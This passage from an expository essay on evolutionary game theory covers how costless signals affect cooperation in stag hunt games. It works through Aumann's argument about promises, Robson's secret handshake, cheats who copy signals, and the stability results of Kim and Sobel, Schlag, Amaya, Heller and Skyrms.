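| Charness's game, act first | 95 of 180 | 66% | 57% |
| Clark and colleagues' second game | 13 of 120 | 100% | 89% |

Hare hunters usually lied when they had something to gain and rarely did otherwise. The numbers are small, but they support Aumann's view of speakers. In Charness's own games, hare hunters were about equally likely to lie whether they chose their move before or after sending the message. A "stag" message was much less reliable when senders chose first because many more of them were hunting hare.

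The evidence fits the second part of the argument less well. In the rerun of Clark and colleagues' game, every sender said "stag", so the message could not help a listener tell one sender from another. Yet 84% of pairs reached all-stag, compared with 17% in the Barcelona game that had the same threshold and no messages. By Aumann's reasoning, the messages should have changed nothing. Evidently a message can affect behaviour without separating honest speakers from dishonest ones, as Farrell's reply to Aumann would suggest.

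Aumann's argument wrongly predicts what people will do when one of them makes a promise and then acts. It explains much better why such promises can stop working. In Manchester, people kept saying "stag" in about four out of five messages, although even those who had just agreed on stag hunted hare half the time.

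## How can a signal without meaning break up hare hunting?

The students in Manchester and Barcelona knew what the word "stag" meant and had to decide whether to believe it. Players in an evolving population may have no such word. They send A or B, neither of which stands for anything, and they don't ask why a partner sent it. Even so, these signals can break up a hare-hunting population that a few stag hunters could never change without them.

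### Eight strategies

We can write each of the eight strategies as the signal to send, the act on hearing A and the act on hearing B. For example, a player with the strategy (A, hare, stag) sends A and hunts stag only with partners who send B. The eight strategies describe four kinds of hunter, each with one version that sends A and one that sends B.

| | Sends A | Sends B |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunter** | (A, stag, stag) | (B, stag, stag) |
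| **Same-signal hunter** | (A, stag, hare) | (B, hare, stag) |
| **Other-signal hunter** | (A, hare, stag) | (B, stag, hare) |
| **Hare hunter** | (A, hare, hare) | (B, hare, hare) |

Zollman's *Talking to Neighbors* calls same-signal hunters Nationalists and other-signal hunters Individualists. Two same-signal hunters hunt stag together if they send the same signal, and two other-signal hunters do so if one sends A and the other sends B. Otherwise, both hunters in the pair hunt hare. If a same-signal hunter who sends A meets an other-signal hunter who sends B, the other-signal hunter hunts stag alone and gets nothing.

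### The secret handshake

Suppose everyone in Aumann's game plays (A, hare, hare) and earns 7. Then a few mutants arrive who play one of the other seven strategies.

Four of the seven strategies involve hunting stag on hearing A. Mutants who play any of these hunt stag alone in nearly every meeting, earn almost nothing and die out. Mutants who play either of two other strategies earn 7 at first, like the natives. A mutant who plays (B, hare, hare) sends a new signal that nobody responds to, and one who plays (A, hare, stag) would respond to a signal that nobody sends.

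That leaves (B, hare, stag), the same-signal hunter who sends B. On meeting a native, this mutant hears A, hunts hare and gets 7. On meeting another mutant of the same kind, it hears B, hunts stag and gets 9. If these mutants make up a share e of the population, they earn on average

7(1 − e) + 9e = 7 + 2e,

while the natives still earn 7. The mutants do better however few they are. They don't have to reach the stag threshold of 7/8, because they hunt stag only with partners who will hunt it too.

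The economist Arthur Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games*, introduced this mechanism and called it the secret handshake. He argued that it can destroy any evolutionarily stable strategy that has a lower payoff than another. Skyrms adds that the signal doesn't have to be secret, as long as the hare hunters aren't already using it for something else.

The invasion starts slowly because handshakers seldom meet each other while they are rare. Under the replicator dynamics, their share e grows at the rate 2e²(1 − e). They take about 51 units of time to grow from 1% of the population to half, and about 500 if they start from 0.1%. Growing from half to 99% takes less than 3. By contrast, a few mutants who hunt stag with everyone die out almost at once.

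The handshake makes as large a difference in a small group. In the earlier model of 20 people who all meet one another, 18 of them had to switch by mistake in the same round to break up hare hunting in Aumann's game. Two handshakers are enough to start an invasion. Each meets 18 natives and one other handshaker and averages 7.11, while the natives average 7. The two don't have to appear at the same time, because a lone handshaker earns 7 like everyone else and may survive until a second one appears.

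Natives in some other games could defend themselves. Schlag (1993), in *Cheap Talk and Evolutionary Dynamics*, studied games in which both players always get the same payoff, for example 2 if both choose the better act, 1 if both choose the worse one and 0 if they choose differently. Natives who normally choose the worse act could punish anyone who sends B by switching to the better act. A handshaker chooses the worse act on hearing A, so it would then get 0. Hare hunters can't punish a handshaker this way, because a hare is always worth at least d. If natives in Aumann's game responded to B by hunting stag, the handshaker would get 8 instead of 7, and the natives would get 0.

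It also matters that the signal is free. If sending B lowered the sender's payoff by k points, handshakers would earn 7 + 2e − k, which is more than the natives earn only if e is above k/2. If k were 0.1, more than 5% of the population would have to start using the handshake at about the same time. Two or three mutants can begin cooperating because the signal is free, although Aumann distrusted promises that anyone could make for nothing.

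### Cheats who copy the signal

A hare hunter can also send B. The strategy (B, hare, hare) made no difference when everyone else sent A, but it does once there are handshakers to exploit. The payoffs to the player on the left are then:

| | Meets native | Meets handshaker | Meets cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Native** (A, hare, hare) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **Handshaker** (B, hare, stag) | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| **Cheat** (B, hare, hare) | 7 | 8 | 7 |

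Let e be the share of handshakers, f the share of cheats, and the rest natives. The average payoffs are:

- Handshakers: 7(1 − e − f) + 9e = 7 + 2e − 7f.
- Cheats: 7(1 − e − f) + 8e + 7f = 7 + e.
- Natives: 7.

Handshakers therefore earn e − 7f more than cheats, so they do better only if they outnumber cheats by more than seven to one, making up more than 7/8 of those who send B. This is the stag threshold of Aumann's game, but it now applies only to the group that sends B, which may be a tiny part of the population. The required ratio is more than three to one in the basic game and more than one to one in the 15-point game.

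If handshakers outnumber cheats by more than seven to one at the start, the ratio keeps growing and handshakers take over. Below that ratio, they eventually disappear as cheats gain on them, although they may spread at first. Suppose 2% of the population are handshakers and 0.4% are cheats, a ratio of five to one. Handshakers earn 7.012 and natives 7, so handshakers begin to replace natives. But cheats earn 7.02 and spread faster, until they are common enough that handshakers earn less than natives.

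Cheats have this advantage over natives because a hare hunter in Aumann's game gains a point when the partner hunts stag. In the basic game, a cheat earns 3 from everyone, as a native does. Enough cheats can still ruin the handshake in that game, but they don't multiply by exploiting it.

Aumann's objection therefore also applies to players who cannot reason. A cheat, like Aumann's insincere speaker, sends the cooperative signal and hunts hare. But Aumann's listener has to allow for an insincere speaker from the start, whereas cheats do no harm until they appear in the population. To stop the invasion, cheats must make up more than one in 700 of the population if they appear when handshakers are 1% of it, and more than 7% if they appear when handshakers are half of it.

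An early cheat is particularly damaging in a small group. Suppose two of the 20 people above are handshakers and one is a cheat. Each handshaker gets 9 from the other, nothing from the cheat and 7 from each of the 17 natives, an average of 6.74. This is less than the natives' 7, so a single cheat is enough to reverse the invasion. Handshakers would earn more than a lone cheat only if there were at least ten of them.

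### Why the same trick fails in a prisoner's dilemma

The handshake can also start cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 1, 4, 2, and everyone sends A and defects, earning 2. Mutants who send B and cooperate only with others who send B still get 2 against the natives but get 3 with each other, so they spread.

When cheats are present, handshakers average 2 + e − f and cheats average 2 + 2e, so handshakers earn e + f less, however much they outnumber the cheats. In a population of handshakers only, the first cheat gets 4 while everyone else gets 3. Robson accordingly found that mutants could bring about the better outcome in a single prisoner's dilemma for a time, but not permanently. In Aumann's game, by contrast, the first cheat among established handshakers gets 8 while they get 9, and cheats would have to make up more than an eighth of the population to gain ground.

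The difference also affects what happens after the invasion. Once everyone sends B and hunts stag, players no longer need the handshake that got stag hunting started. They might stop distinguishing between the signals and hunt stag with anyone, or start sending A and B at random. Skyrms points out that this doesn't matter in a stag hunt, because when everyone else cooperates, nobody can do better by not cooperating.

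Cooperation can return to a prisoner's dilemma after defectors have taken over. *Trust, Signals, and the Evolution of Cooperation*, a Schweizer Monat magazine essay on evolutionary models of the social contract, describes an "unending race" in which cooperators adopt a new signal, defectors copy it, and other cooperators switch to another. A larger supply of signals helps the cooperators. Wiseman and Yilankaya's *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* also allows the signal to be costly. According to the published version, players cooperate a positive fraction of the time as mutations become extremely rare. That rules out permanent defection, but the fraction could be small.

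Dividing the population into groups can help more. In a model by Robson and Philippe Gregoire, which Robson summarises in *Selected Abstracts*, players imitate others both inside and outside their own group. Two handshakers can take over a group of defectors, and a single cheat, whose strategy they call a "sucker punch", can then take over a group of handshakers. With at least three groups, everyone always cooperates in the limit as mutations become rare, even though defection needs fewer mutants to spread. This is probably because players in a group taken over by cheats copy the more successful players in groups that are still cooperating.

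Robson drew a stronger conclusion for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the handshake seemed to him to make cooperation "ultimately inevitable". In the earlier version with a 0.6 chance of another round, mutants who send B, play Trigger with others who send B and always defect against everyone else would get 5 from the natives and 7.5 from one another. Because repetition turns the game into a stag hunt, the mutants can also resist cheats, provided they outnumber the cheats by more than two to one. But "inevitable" is too strong unless an unused signal and a large enough majority over the cheats are certain to arise eventually.

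### When hare hunters already use both signals

So far, none of the natives has sent B. Suppose instead that half the hare hunters in Aumann's game send A and half send B, for no particular reason. A mutant who hunts stag on hearing B now gets 7 against natives who send A and nothing against those who send B. It averages 3.5 and soon dies out. Mutants would do no better with A as their handshake. Schlag compares this to jamming, because mutants cannot recognise one another when natives are already sending every available signal.

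These natives behave exactly like the cheats, although they have no handshakers to exploit when the mutants arrive. The seven-to-one rule therefore applies to them too. If a share u of the hare hunters already send B, handshakers will take over only if e is greater than 7u(1 − e), or

e > 7u / (1 + 7u).

| Hare hunters who already send B | Share of handshakers needed |
|---|---|
| None | Any |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% |
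| 1 in 100 | 6.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 41% |
| Half | 78% |
| All | 87.5% |

The last figure is the ordinary stag threshold, since B carries no information if everyone sends it. If half the hare hunters send B, the handshake reduces the required share of cooperators only from 87.5% to 78%. Even if only one hare hunter in a hundred sends B, mutants who make up 5% of the population will fail.

Having more signals helps handshakers, but less so if the natives use them all. If the natives use ten signals equally, a tenth of them send whichever signal the handshakers adopt, and the handshakers need to make up 41% of the population to succeed. With an eleventh signal that no native used, any number of handshakers could succeed. Having at least one unused signal matters most, and a longer list makes that more likely.

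The order in which mutations occur can also decide the outcome. A handshaker differs from a native in that it sends B and responds to B by hunting stag. Both changes might happen in one mutant, or one after the other. If the response comes first, players with the strategy (A, hare, stag) lose nothing, because nobody sends B. If some of them later start sending B, they become handshakers with an unused signal and can begin to invade.

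If players instead change their signal first, adopting the strategy (B, hare, hare), they also lose nothing. Some of them might later begin to respond to B by hunting stag, but the rest will still send B and hunt hare. For stag hunting to spread, the new handshakers must make up more than 7/8 of the players sending B. The order of the two changes can therefore determine whether they lead to stag hunting or leave everyone hunting hare.

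Neither A nor B is better suited to cooperation, so chance decides which signal becomes the handshake. Suppose hare hunters send A, while same-signal hunters sending B make up 2% of the population and those sending C make up 1%. The B group earns 7.04 and the C group 7.02. Both grow as the hare hunters decline, but the B group grows faster and eventually displaces the C group. Until then, the two groups miss chances to hunt stag together, because each hunts stag with its own members but hare with the other group. Schweizer Monat describes the same competition in the basic game, where the handshake with the head start wins.

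How often hare hunting breaks up in this way depends on where new signals come from. Robson's mutants arrive with a signal that the natives don't have and use it to recognise each other. Schlag objects that Robson considered only some of the possible mutants and so did not fully establish that the better outcome is stable. Schlag also shows that in games where players do best by choosing different acts, an endless supply of new signals can let new kinds of mutant keep entering forever.

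His own model has a fixed list of signals, which seems more realistic for animals with a few calls or people with a few customary gestures. Natives could then already be using every signal on the list, which would block the handshake. But a hare hunter surrounded by other hare hunters gets the same payoff whichever signal it sends, so the shares sending A and B can drift. A signal that natives use today may later fall out of use, making the handshake possible.

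## When is stag hunting the only stable outcome?

A few handshakers can move a population away from hunting hare if the hare hunters leave a signal unused. It is harder to say whether the population must end up hunting stag and whether it will then keep doing so. Economists have proved results both ways, and the difference often comes from an assumption that looks minor.

### One change at a time

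*An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-Play Communication* (Kim and Sobel, 1995) gives the most encouraging result. In its model, players have one of two fixed roles, and everyone in one role meets everyone in the other. Suppose ten beaters, who drive the stag, and ten archers, who shoot it, play Aumann's game in pairs of one beater and one archer. After each round, one player may switch, but only to a strategy that does at least as well against the present population as their current one. Switching continues even when everyone earns the same.

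If everyone sends A and hunts hare whatever they hear, they all earn 7. They can get from there to stag hunting in three steps:

1. One by one, the archers change their response to B from hare to stag. This costs them nothing, because nobody sends B.
2. A beater starts sending B and hunting stag. If all ten archers have changed, he earns 9 from each of them.
3. The other beaters do the same, since it earns them 9 instead of 7. The archers now earn 9 as well.

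The first step is drift. Before anyone has sent B, the archers become willing to hunt stag with anyone who sends it, so a secret handshake is unnecessary.

Cheats can interrupt the process. Once even one archer would respond to B by hunting stag, a beater can earn 7.1 by sending B and hunting hare. The archer hunts stag alone whenever he meets this beater, so he averages only 6.3 and has good reason to go back to hare. The cheat then earns 7, like everyone else, and may drift back to sending A. This can happen many times without preventing a later move to stag hunting.

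Kim and Sobel prove two propositions about games of common interest, in which one outcome gives each player more than any other outcome does. First, the states in which everyone gets this best payoff form a stable set, meaning that the population can move around within the set but never leaves it. Second, there is no other stable set. Together, the propositions imply that a population with at least two signals will reach the best outcome with probability one and stay there.

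Aumann's game meets the definition, because hunting stag together gives each player 9 and no other outcome gives anyone more than 8. Every other stag hunt meets it too, since a is always greater than c. Aumann's argument depended on the extra point that a hare hunter gains when their partner hunts stag, but that point can delay the result, not prevent it.

The rule against harmful changes keeps the population at all-stag. A player who earns 9 can switch only to another strategy that earns 9, and nobody can earn 9 from a partner who doesn't also earn 9. The signals may still drift, but everyone keeps hunting stag.

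### What the proof needs

If players switched only when they gained by it, the first archer would never change his response to B, and everyone would go on hunting hare. So the drift must never stop, and it must be able to produce any response to an unused signal.

The ban on harmful changes can be relaxed a little. Kim and Sobel note that if other players always correct a harmful change immediately, the population never differs from an all-stag state by more than one player's strategy. If harmful changes could accumulate, enough of them could move the population away from all-stag, as in the models with rare mistakes.

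Players must also change strategies one at a time. Suppose everyone sends A and hunts stag whatever they hear. An archer loses nothing by deciding to hunt hare if he hears B, and a beater loses nothing by starting to send B. But if both switch after the same round, the beater will hunt stag alone when they meet. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Pre-Play Communication and Efficiency in Games* (Amaya, 2004) describes a model by Andreas Blume in which large parts of a population adjust at once. In that model, whether the better equilibrium prevails depends on how risky it is and how many signals there are.

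Kim and Sobel can't say how long the population will take, but they suspect it could be long, because their route requires one side to change while the other stays the same. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose each archer's response to B is equally likely to be stag or hare at any moment. A beater can switch to sending B and hunting stag without loss if at least eight of the ten archers would respond with stag, which has a probability of about 5%. With a hundred archers, at least 78 would have to respond with stag, and the probability falls to about one in 126 million. In *When Does Evolution Lead to Efficiency in Communication Games?*, Schlag (1994) objects that the proof relies on events that become vanishingly rare as the population grows. A large population could therefore take extremely long to reach stag hunting, even though it does so with probability one.

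Unlimited drift also prevents the model from making a useful prediction about a prisoner's dilemma. Archers who always defect can drift towards cooperating with anyone who sends B. Beaters then send B and defect, and the archers eventually go back to defecting. Later, the archers may exploit the beaters. Kim and Sobel show that every efficient outcome keeps coming back, but they can't say how much time the population spends at each. In a stag hunt, signals from one side are enough. If only the beaters can signal, the population still reaches all-stag and stays there, because all-stag is the beaters' favourite outcome and an equilibrium in which either player would lose by deviating.

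### A population split between two signals

The result changes when there are no roles and anyone can meet anyone. Suppose half the population in the 15-point game plays (A, hare, stag) and the other half plays (B, stag, hare). Everyone then hunts stag only with players who send the other signal, so each player gets 7 in the half of meetings where the signals match and 15 in the other half, an average of 11.

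A mutant who sends A could respond to the two signals in three other ways:

| Strategy | Meets a player who sends A | Meets a player who sends B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, hare, stag), already present | 7 | 15 | 11 |
| (A, stag, stag) | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| (A, hare, hare) | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |
| (A, stag, hare) | 0 | 8 | 4 |

The same figures apply to mutants who send B, so no mutant earns more than 7.5. The population also returns to an even split if it drifts away from one. If 60% of players send A, for example, they average 10.2, while those who send B average 11.8 and become more common. So if the definition of evolutionary stability allows a mixture of strategies, this state is stable, even though everyone could be earning 15.

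Schlag calls this a meeting dilemma, because everyone would rather meet someone of the other kind. Players spread over all the signals to avoid their own kind, so there is no unused signal for handshakers. Responses cannot drift either, because players hear both signals all the time and a wrong response to either lowers their payoff.

With n signals, the population splits into n equal groups. A player meets someone from the same group with probability 1/n and gets d, and otherwise gets a. The average payoff is

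d/n + a(1 − 1/n) = a − (a − d)/n.

| Signals | Pairs that hunt stag | Average in the 15-point game | Average in Aumann's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 11 | 8 |
| 3 | 67% | 12.33 | 8.33 |
| 10 | 90% | 14.2 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 99% | 14.92 | 8.98 |

The loss is large with two signals and almost disappears with a hundred, which Schlag suggests could explain why large sets of signals emerge. He proved that only the other-signal state and the best outcome are evolutionarily stable in games with two acts and two unequal equilibria where both players always get the same payoff. Players in a stag hunt don't always get the same payoff, but the other-signal state is stable in every stag hunt, because hare is always the better response to hare and stag to stag.

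More signals may not help if there is a third act. Suppose two players get 3, 2 or 1 if they both choose the best, middle or worst act, and nothing if they choose differently. A population can settle into choosing the worst act with partners who send the same signal and the middle act with everyone else. With n signals, its average payoff is 2 − 1/n, which is always below 2. Nobody chooses the best act, so a mutant who tried it would get nothing from the others.

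### Why the proofs disagree

In 1991, the economist Karl Wärneryd proved that in simple coordination games with two acts, a pure strategy, one that involves no randomising, is neutrally stable only if it produces the best outcome. The same is true in a stag hunt. Suppose everyone sends A and hunts hare on hearing it. If they respond to B with hare, handshakers can invade. If they respond to B with stag, a mutant can send B, hunt stag and get a payoff of a from everyone. The other-signal state does not contradict this proof, because it needs at least two pure strategies and Wärneryd considered only populations in which everyone uses the same one.

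Neutral stability allows a wider range of outcomes once populations can be mixed. Banerjee and Weibull (2000), in *Neutrally Stable Outcomes in Cheap–Talk Coordination Games*, show that a game with two acts and a finite list of signals has only finitely many neutrally stable outcomes. Longer lists allow more outcomes, which cluster only around the best payoff. The working-paper version, *Neutrally Stable Outcomes in Cheap Talk Games*, adds that the set of outcomes does not depend on which equilibrium is risk-dominant. Banerjee and Weibull contrast this with strategic stability, a test designed for reasoning players, which permits payoffs arbitrarily close to any value between those of the two equilibria when there are enough signals.

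For example, suppose the 15-point game has three signals, but the other-signal hunters use only A and B and would respond to C by hunting hare. A mutant who sends C can get at most 7 and can't invade a population that averages 11. So with three signals, a population can be neutrally stable at an average of 11, 12.33 or 15. It can also be neutrally stable at 7 if the hare hunters already use all three signals, which leaves no unused signal for a handshake.

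However, a population that averages 11 and never uses C is still vulnerable to drift. Its members may gradually become willing to hunt stag when they hear C, and anyone who then sends C and always hunts stag will earn 15. Drift cannot create this opportunity if the other-signal hunters use all three signals.

Roles remove even that obstacle, which explains most of Schlag's disagreement with Kim and Sobel. Suppose the beaters and archers are both split between A and B, and 60% of the archers happen to send A. Beaters then average 11.8 if they send B and 10.2 if they send A, so more beaters turn to B. That makes A better for the archers, and the imbalance grows until all the archers send A, all the beaters send B and everyone hunts stag. In a population without roles, a signal becomes less profitable as more players use it, because they more often meet others who send the same signal. This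 doesn't happen with roles, because beaters meet only archers.

Schlag concludes that some of the coordination other authors had credited to signals comes from roles. Kim and Sobel think the difficulties of a single population are artificial. Their result extends to a single population if every player has a chance to switch and there are at least two signals per player. Twenty hunters would then need at least 40 signals, which may be realistic for people with a language but not for animals with a few calls. Schlag offers the inefficient state as a caution and doesn't claim it is common.

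### Signals that listeners mishear

In Bhaskar's *Noisy communication and the evolution of cooperation* (1998), a listener may receive a different signal from the one their partner sent, without the partner knowing. Bhaskar proves that every neutrally stable strategy in this model is efficient.

Noise can help by removing the punishment of an unused signal. In the games where natives can keep out handshakers by switching to the better act on hearing B, natives who always hear correctly never have to carry out this threat. But if they sometimes mishear A as B, they switch while their partners still choose the worse act, and both get less. Natives who don't switch do better, so the punishment dies out.

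Hare hunters in a stag hunt have no such punishment, but noise may protect them. Suppose everyone in Aumann's game sends A and hunts hare, and players mishear one signal in a hundred. A native who would hunt stag on hearing B now sometimes does so alone, so the population no longer drifts toward such natives. A handshaker loses 7 points each time it makes the same mistake. Handshakers therefore earn less than natives until they make up about 3.6% of the population.

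This obstacle shrinks if there are many signals and players rarely mistake A for any particular one. If handshakers choose a signal that others confuse with A only once in 10,000 meetings, they need to make up only about 0.035% of the population. Schlag reports that an early version of Bhaskar's model had infinitely many signals, which may be why noise favours efficiency in that model. That version also assigned players to roles at random. In a population without roles, a little noise would not break up the other-signal state, because mutants earn only 7.5 when everyone else earns 11.

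### A slight preference for honesty

Stefano Demichelis and Jörgen Weibull (2008) assume that signals already have meanings. In their model, a player can promise a particular act or send a message that promises nothing. Players dislike breaking a promise, but they never give up any payoff to avoid doing so, so this dislike matters only when payoffs are equal. Such a weak preference could not make the promise credible in Aumann's game, but in this evolutionary model it makes the best outcome the only stable one.

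To see why, suppose other-signal hunters send "stag", "hare" and the neutral message equally often. Those who say "stag" lie when they meet each other, and those who say "hare" lie when they meet someone who sent a different message. All three groups earn the same, so the preference for honesty is enough to make everyone favour the neutral message.

The groups could remain indifferent only if nobody lied. A player who said "hare" would then have to hunt hare even after hearing an honest "stag", earning 8 instead of 9 in Aumann's game. So no state that uses all three messages can survive. Drift can undermine any state that leaves a message unused and falls short of the best outcome.

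Heller (2014), in *Language, Meaning, and Games*, objects that the result depends on players preferring honesty only when payoffs are tied. Suppose instead that each lie in the 15-point game lowers the liar's payoff by 0.1 points. The three groups can then balance this loss against the risk of meeting a member of the same group, with 33.8% sending the neutral message, 33.3% saying "stag" and 32.9% saying "hare". Each group averages 12.3 points after the deduction for lying, and the inefficient state survives almost unchanged.

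Heller adds that players could reach the same efficient result without caring about honesty if one signal were slightly harder to pronounce and they avoided it whenever payoffs tied. Even if players do care about honesty only when payoffs tie, the population may stay close to the inefficient state. As more players switch to the neutral message, they meet each other more often and earn less, so some of them switch back.

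This is a strong objection if lying slightly lowers the liar's payoff, as it might for animals whose payoffs are numbers of offspring. It is less clear how people who already speak a language would reach the state Heller describes, because most of those who say "hare" in that state go on to hunt stag.

### When signals change faster than acts

So far, players could change their acts as easily as their signals. Amaya thinks this is unrealistic for many economic choices, because a firm can change what it says much faster than it can build a factory. In Amaya's model, players only occasionally change which acts they can carry out, but they adjust their signals immediately.

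Suppose hunters need spears for stag and nets for hare. Everyone in Aumann's game has only nets until a few newcomers arrive with both and use B as a handshake. A hunter with only nets gets 8 instead of 7 from anyone who mistakes him for a newcomer, so all the hare hunters immediately start sending B. The newcomers can then no longer recognise one another and have to hunt hare too. In the earlier account of the handshake, cheats first had to appear by mutation, but here the whole population can cheat as soon as the newcomers arrive.

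Amaya compares this with a game in which hunting hare while the partner hunts stag pays 6 instead of 8. This makes c less than d, so the game is not strictly a stag hunt. Hunters with only nets now lose a point if a newcomer mistakes them for one of the group, so they choose a different signal. If newcomers make up 10% of the population, they average 7.2 while the others average 7, so the newcomers spread.

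In general, Amaya finds that if the promise to hunt stag is strictly self-signalling, all-stag is the only stable outcome in which everyone chooses the same act. If a hare hunter gains by deceiving the partner, all-hare is stable too, even with extra signals, because the hare hunters can copy whichever signal the newcomers use. Risk dominance doesn't explain the difference, since hare is risk-dominant in both games. Aumann's distinction between the two kinds of game therefore also holds for players who adapt instead of reasoning about each other's motives.

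All-hare is only weakly stable in Amaya's main model. In Aumann's game, hunters with both kinds of equipment earn as much as the others, so they could become more common by drift and eventually succeed. Amaya prevents this by giving the second set of equipment a small upkeep cost that counts only when payoffs are tied. Heller's criticism of tie-breaking matters less here, because a small real cost would also keep these hunters out.

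If signals change slowly and acts change fast, the result is reversed. For example, an animal may inherit a marking it can't change but still adjust how it behaves towards others that have it. Hare hunters without the marking can't imitate it, and Amaya argues informally that the handshake then works whether or not hare hunters would gain by cheating.

### Players who want different things

Players in a stag hunt agree on the best outcome, but people often signal because they don't know what the other person wants. In Heller and Kuzmics's example, two pedestrians must pass each other. Each has a private reason to prefer left or right, and both would rather agree on a side than collide.

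Heller and Kuzmics look for equilibria that further talk could not improve for both players. In the pedestrian game, these are exactly the strategies in which the players never collide, choose the side they both prefer if there is one, and reveal which side they prefer but not how strongly. One example is "Go left unless both of us signal right." Such a rule works however preferences are distributed in the population. Heller and Kuzmics also interpret their condition in evolutionary terms. If both players could do better after exchanging signals, a group of mutants could use a further signal as a handshake and move to the better equilibrium.

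When everyone knows the payoffs of a stag hunt, only equilibria that lead to all-stag meet this condition. It rules out the other-signal state because two players who have both sent A could signal again before hunting hare. If they use the same rule in the second round, they hunt hare only if their signals match twice. In the 15-point game, their average payoff rises from 11 to 13, and each extra round halves the remaining loss. The condition is demanding because it assumes that players can always find another signal and another chance to use it.

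Some stag-hunt-like preferences can still lead players to miscoordinate. Heller and Kuzmics describe a game in which half the players prefer to meet on the left and half on the right. Meeting is worth 2 on a player's preferred side and 1 on the other. Eight players in nine are cautious, because they would lose 15 by choosing their preferred side alone. Everyone announces a preference, and when two players disagree, cautious players give way while bold ones insist. Two cautious players therefore both give way and miss each other, and the rare pairs of bold players miss each other because both insist. As a result, about 80% of disagreements end in failure.

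More talk could improve this outcome, but another agreement could then replace any improved one, so the original equilibrium passes the weaker of two versions of the test. Heller and Kuzmics can rule out such failures only if the outcome each player prefers is also the one that would be risk-dominant for that player. Stag hunters do not meet this condition in either the basic game or Aumann's.

| Assumptions | Source | Conclusion |
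|---|---|---|
| Two roles, endless drift, single changes, no harmful changes | Kim and Sobel | All-stag is the only stable outcome |
| One population, everyone uses the same pure strategy | Wärneryd | Only the best outcome is neutrally stable |
| One population, mixtures allowed, n signals | Schlag | A state with average payoff a − (a − d)/n is also stable |
| The same, but requiring only neutral stability | Banerjee and Weibull | Finitely many outcomes, clustering near the best as signals are added |
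| Listeners sometimes mishear signals | Bhaskar | Every neutrally stable strategy is efficient |
| Honesty matters only in ties | Demichelis and Weibull | Only the best outcome is stable |
| Lying has a small real cost | Heller | Inefficient states survive |
| Signals change faster than acts | Amaya | All-hare is also stable if hare hunters gain by deceiving |
| Players can always talk again | Heller and Kuzmics | All-stag if payoffs are known; failures are possible with some private preferences |

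## How far do signals change where a population ends up?

Stability proofs show where a population can stay, but not how likely it is to get there. The other-signal state, for example, is stable in every stag hunt, but that would matter little if only one starting point in a million led to it. Researchers estimate how often each outcome occurs by starting simulated populations at random points and counting how many end up in each state.

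Skyrms (2002), in *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information*, did this under the replicator dynamics, with two signals and all eight strategies. Zollman reports the results for the 15-point game. Of 10,000 random starting points, 75% led to all-stag, 13% to all-hare and 11% to the other-signal state, in which each half of the population hunts stag only with the other half. (The missing 1% is rounding.)

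Without signals, the stag threshold in this game is 1/2, so a population with a random share of stag hunters is equally likely to end up at all-stag or all-hare. Signals cut the share of starting points that lead to all-hare from 50% to 13%. About two thirds of that difference goes to all-stag, and most of the rest goes to the other-signal state, where half of all pairs still hunt hare.

The comparison is not exact, because random starting points are distributed differently in the two cases. With two strategies, the starting point is the share of stag hunters, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. With eight strategies, it is a list of eight shares. Four of the eight strategies involve hunting stag on hearing A, and their combined share lies between 1/4 and 3/4 in 86% of random draws, compared with 50% for the share of stag hunters in the two-strategy case. Populations with eight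 strategies are therefore less likely to start close to universal stag hunting or universal hare hunting. This doesn't affect the 50% baseline in the 15-point game, where the threshold is exactly in the middle, but it matters a good deal when the threshold is higher.

### Three stag hunts in place of one

With two signals, A and B, the population is in effect playing three stag hunts: one between players who both send A, one between players who both send B, and one between a player who sends A and a player who sends B. The players in each can settle on stag or hare whatever happens in the other two.

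Suppose, as a rough approximation, that players adjust their responses first and their signals only afterwards. In the 15-point game, each kind of pair (A–A, B–B and mixed) then has an even chance of settling on stag, which gives eight equally likely combinations. If A–A pairs settle on stag and B–B pairs on hare, players who send A earn more, so everyone ends up sending A and hunting stag. The same happens with the signals reversed. If A–A and B–B pairs both settle on stag, the population also ends up at all-stag, either immediately because mixed pairs hunt stag too, or after the larger group takes over. The population fails to reach all-stag only if A–A and B–B pairs both settle on hare, which happens in two of the eight combinations. It then reaches the other-signal state if mixed pairs hunt stag, and all-hare if they don't.

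This gives 75% all-stag, 12.5% all-hare and 12.5% other-signal, which is almost exactly what Skyrms found. The approximation is crude, since signals and responses change together. But it suggests that the gain arises because stag hunting has to succeed within only one of two groups before it can spread to everyone.

### Information that disappears

Skyrms attributes the larger basin of all-stag to what he calls transient information. In a later draft of a book, Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, measures the information in a signal by how far it changes probabilities. Let P(act) be the probability that the partner will do something before the player hears the signal, and P(act | signal) the probability afterwards. The information in the signal, in bits, is

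Σ P(act | signal) × log₂ [P(act | signal) / P(act)],

where the sum covers the two acts, stag and hare. If the signal leaves the probabilities as they were, it carries 0 bits. If it turns a 50% chance into a certainty, it carries 1 bit.

Consider a population in the 15-point game in which half the players send A and half send B. When two A-senders meet, each hunts stag with probability 60%. In all other meetings, each player does so with probability 40%. The overall figure is 45%, which is below the threshold, so without signals this population would end up hunting hare. With signals, A-senders do better by hunting stag with one another, because 60% is above the threshold, and everyone does better by hunting hare in the other meetings. If responses again settle before signals change, an A-sender's partners behave as follows:

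| Stage | Partners who send A | A-partners who hunt stag | B-partners who hunt stag | Average information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 60% | 40% | 0.03 bits |
| Responses have settled | 50% | 100% | 0% | 1 bit |
| A is spreading | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0.47 bits |
| End | 100% | 100% | – | 0 bits |

The signals mean almost nothing at the start and nothing at the end, when everybody sends A and hunts stag. In between, they allow A-senders to hunt stag with one another and hunt hare, the safe choice, with everyone else. Anyone who saw only the final state might conclude that signals played no part in producing it.

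In the other-signal state, by contrast, the signals permanently carry 1 bit of information. Half the partners send each signal, and an A-sender can be certain that those who send B will hunt stag and those who send A won't.

Signals can therefore stay informative even in a game where every player wants the partner to hunt stag. In the other-signal state, either signal gets half of a player's partners to hunt stag, so nobody gains by switching signals. At all-stag the signals are uninformative, as one would expect from Aumann's argument, but they helped bring the population there rather than to all-hare.

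### Harsher payoffs

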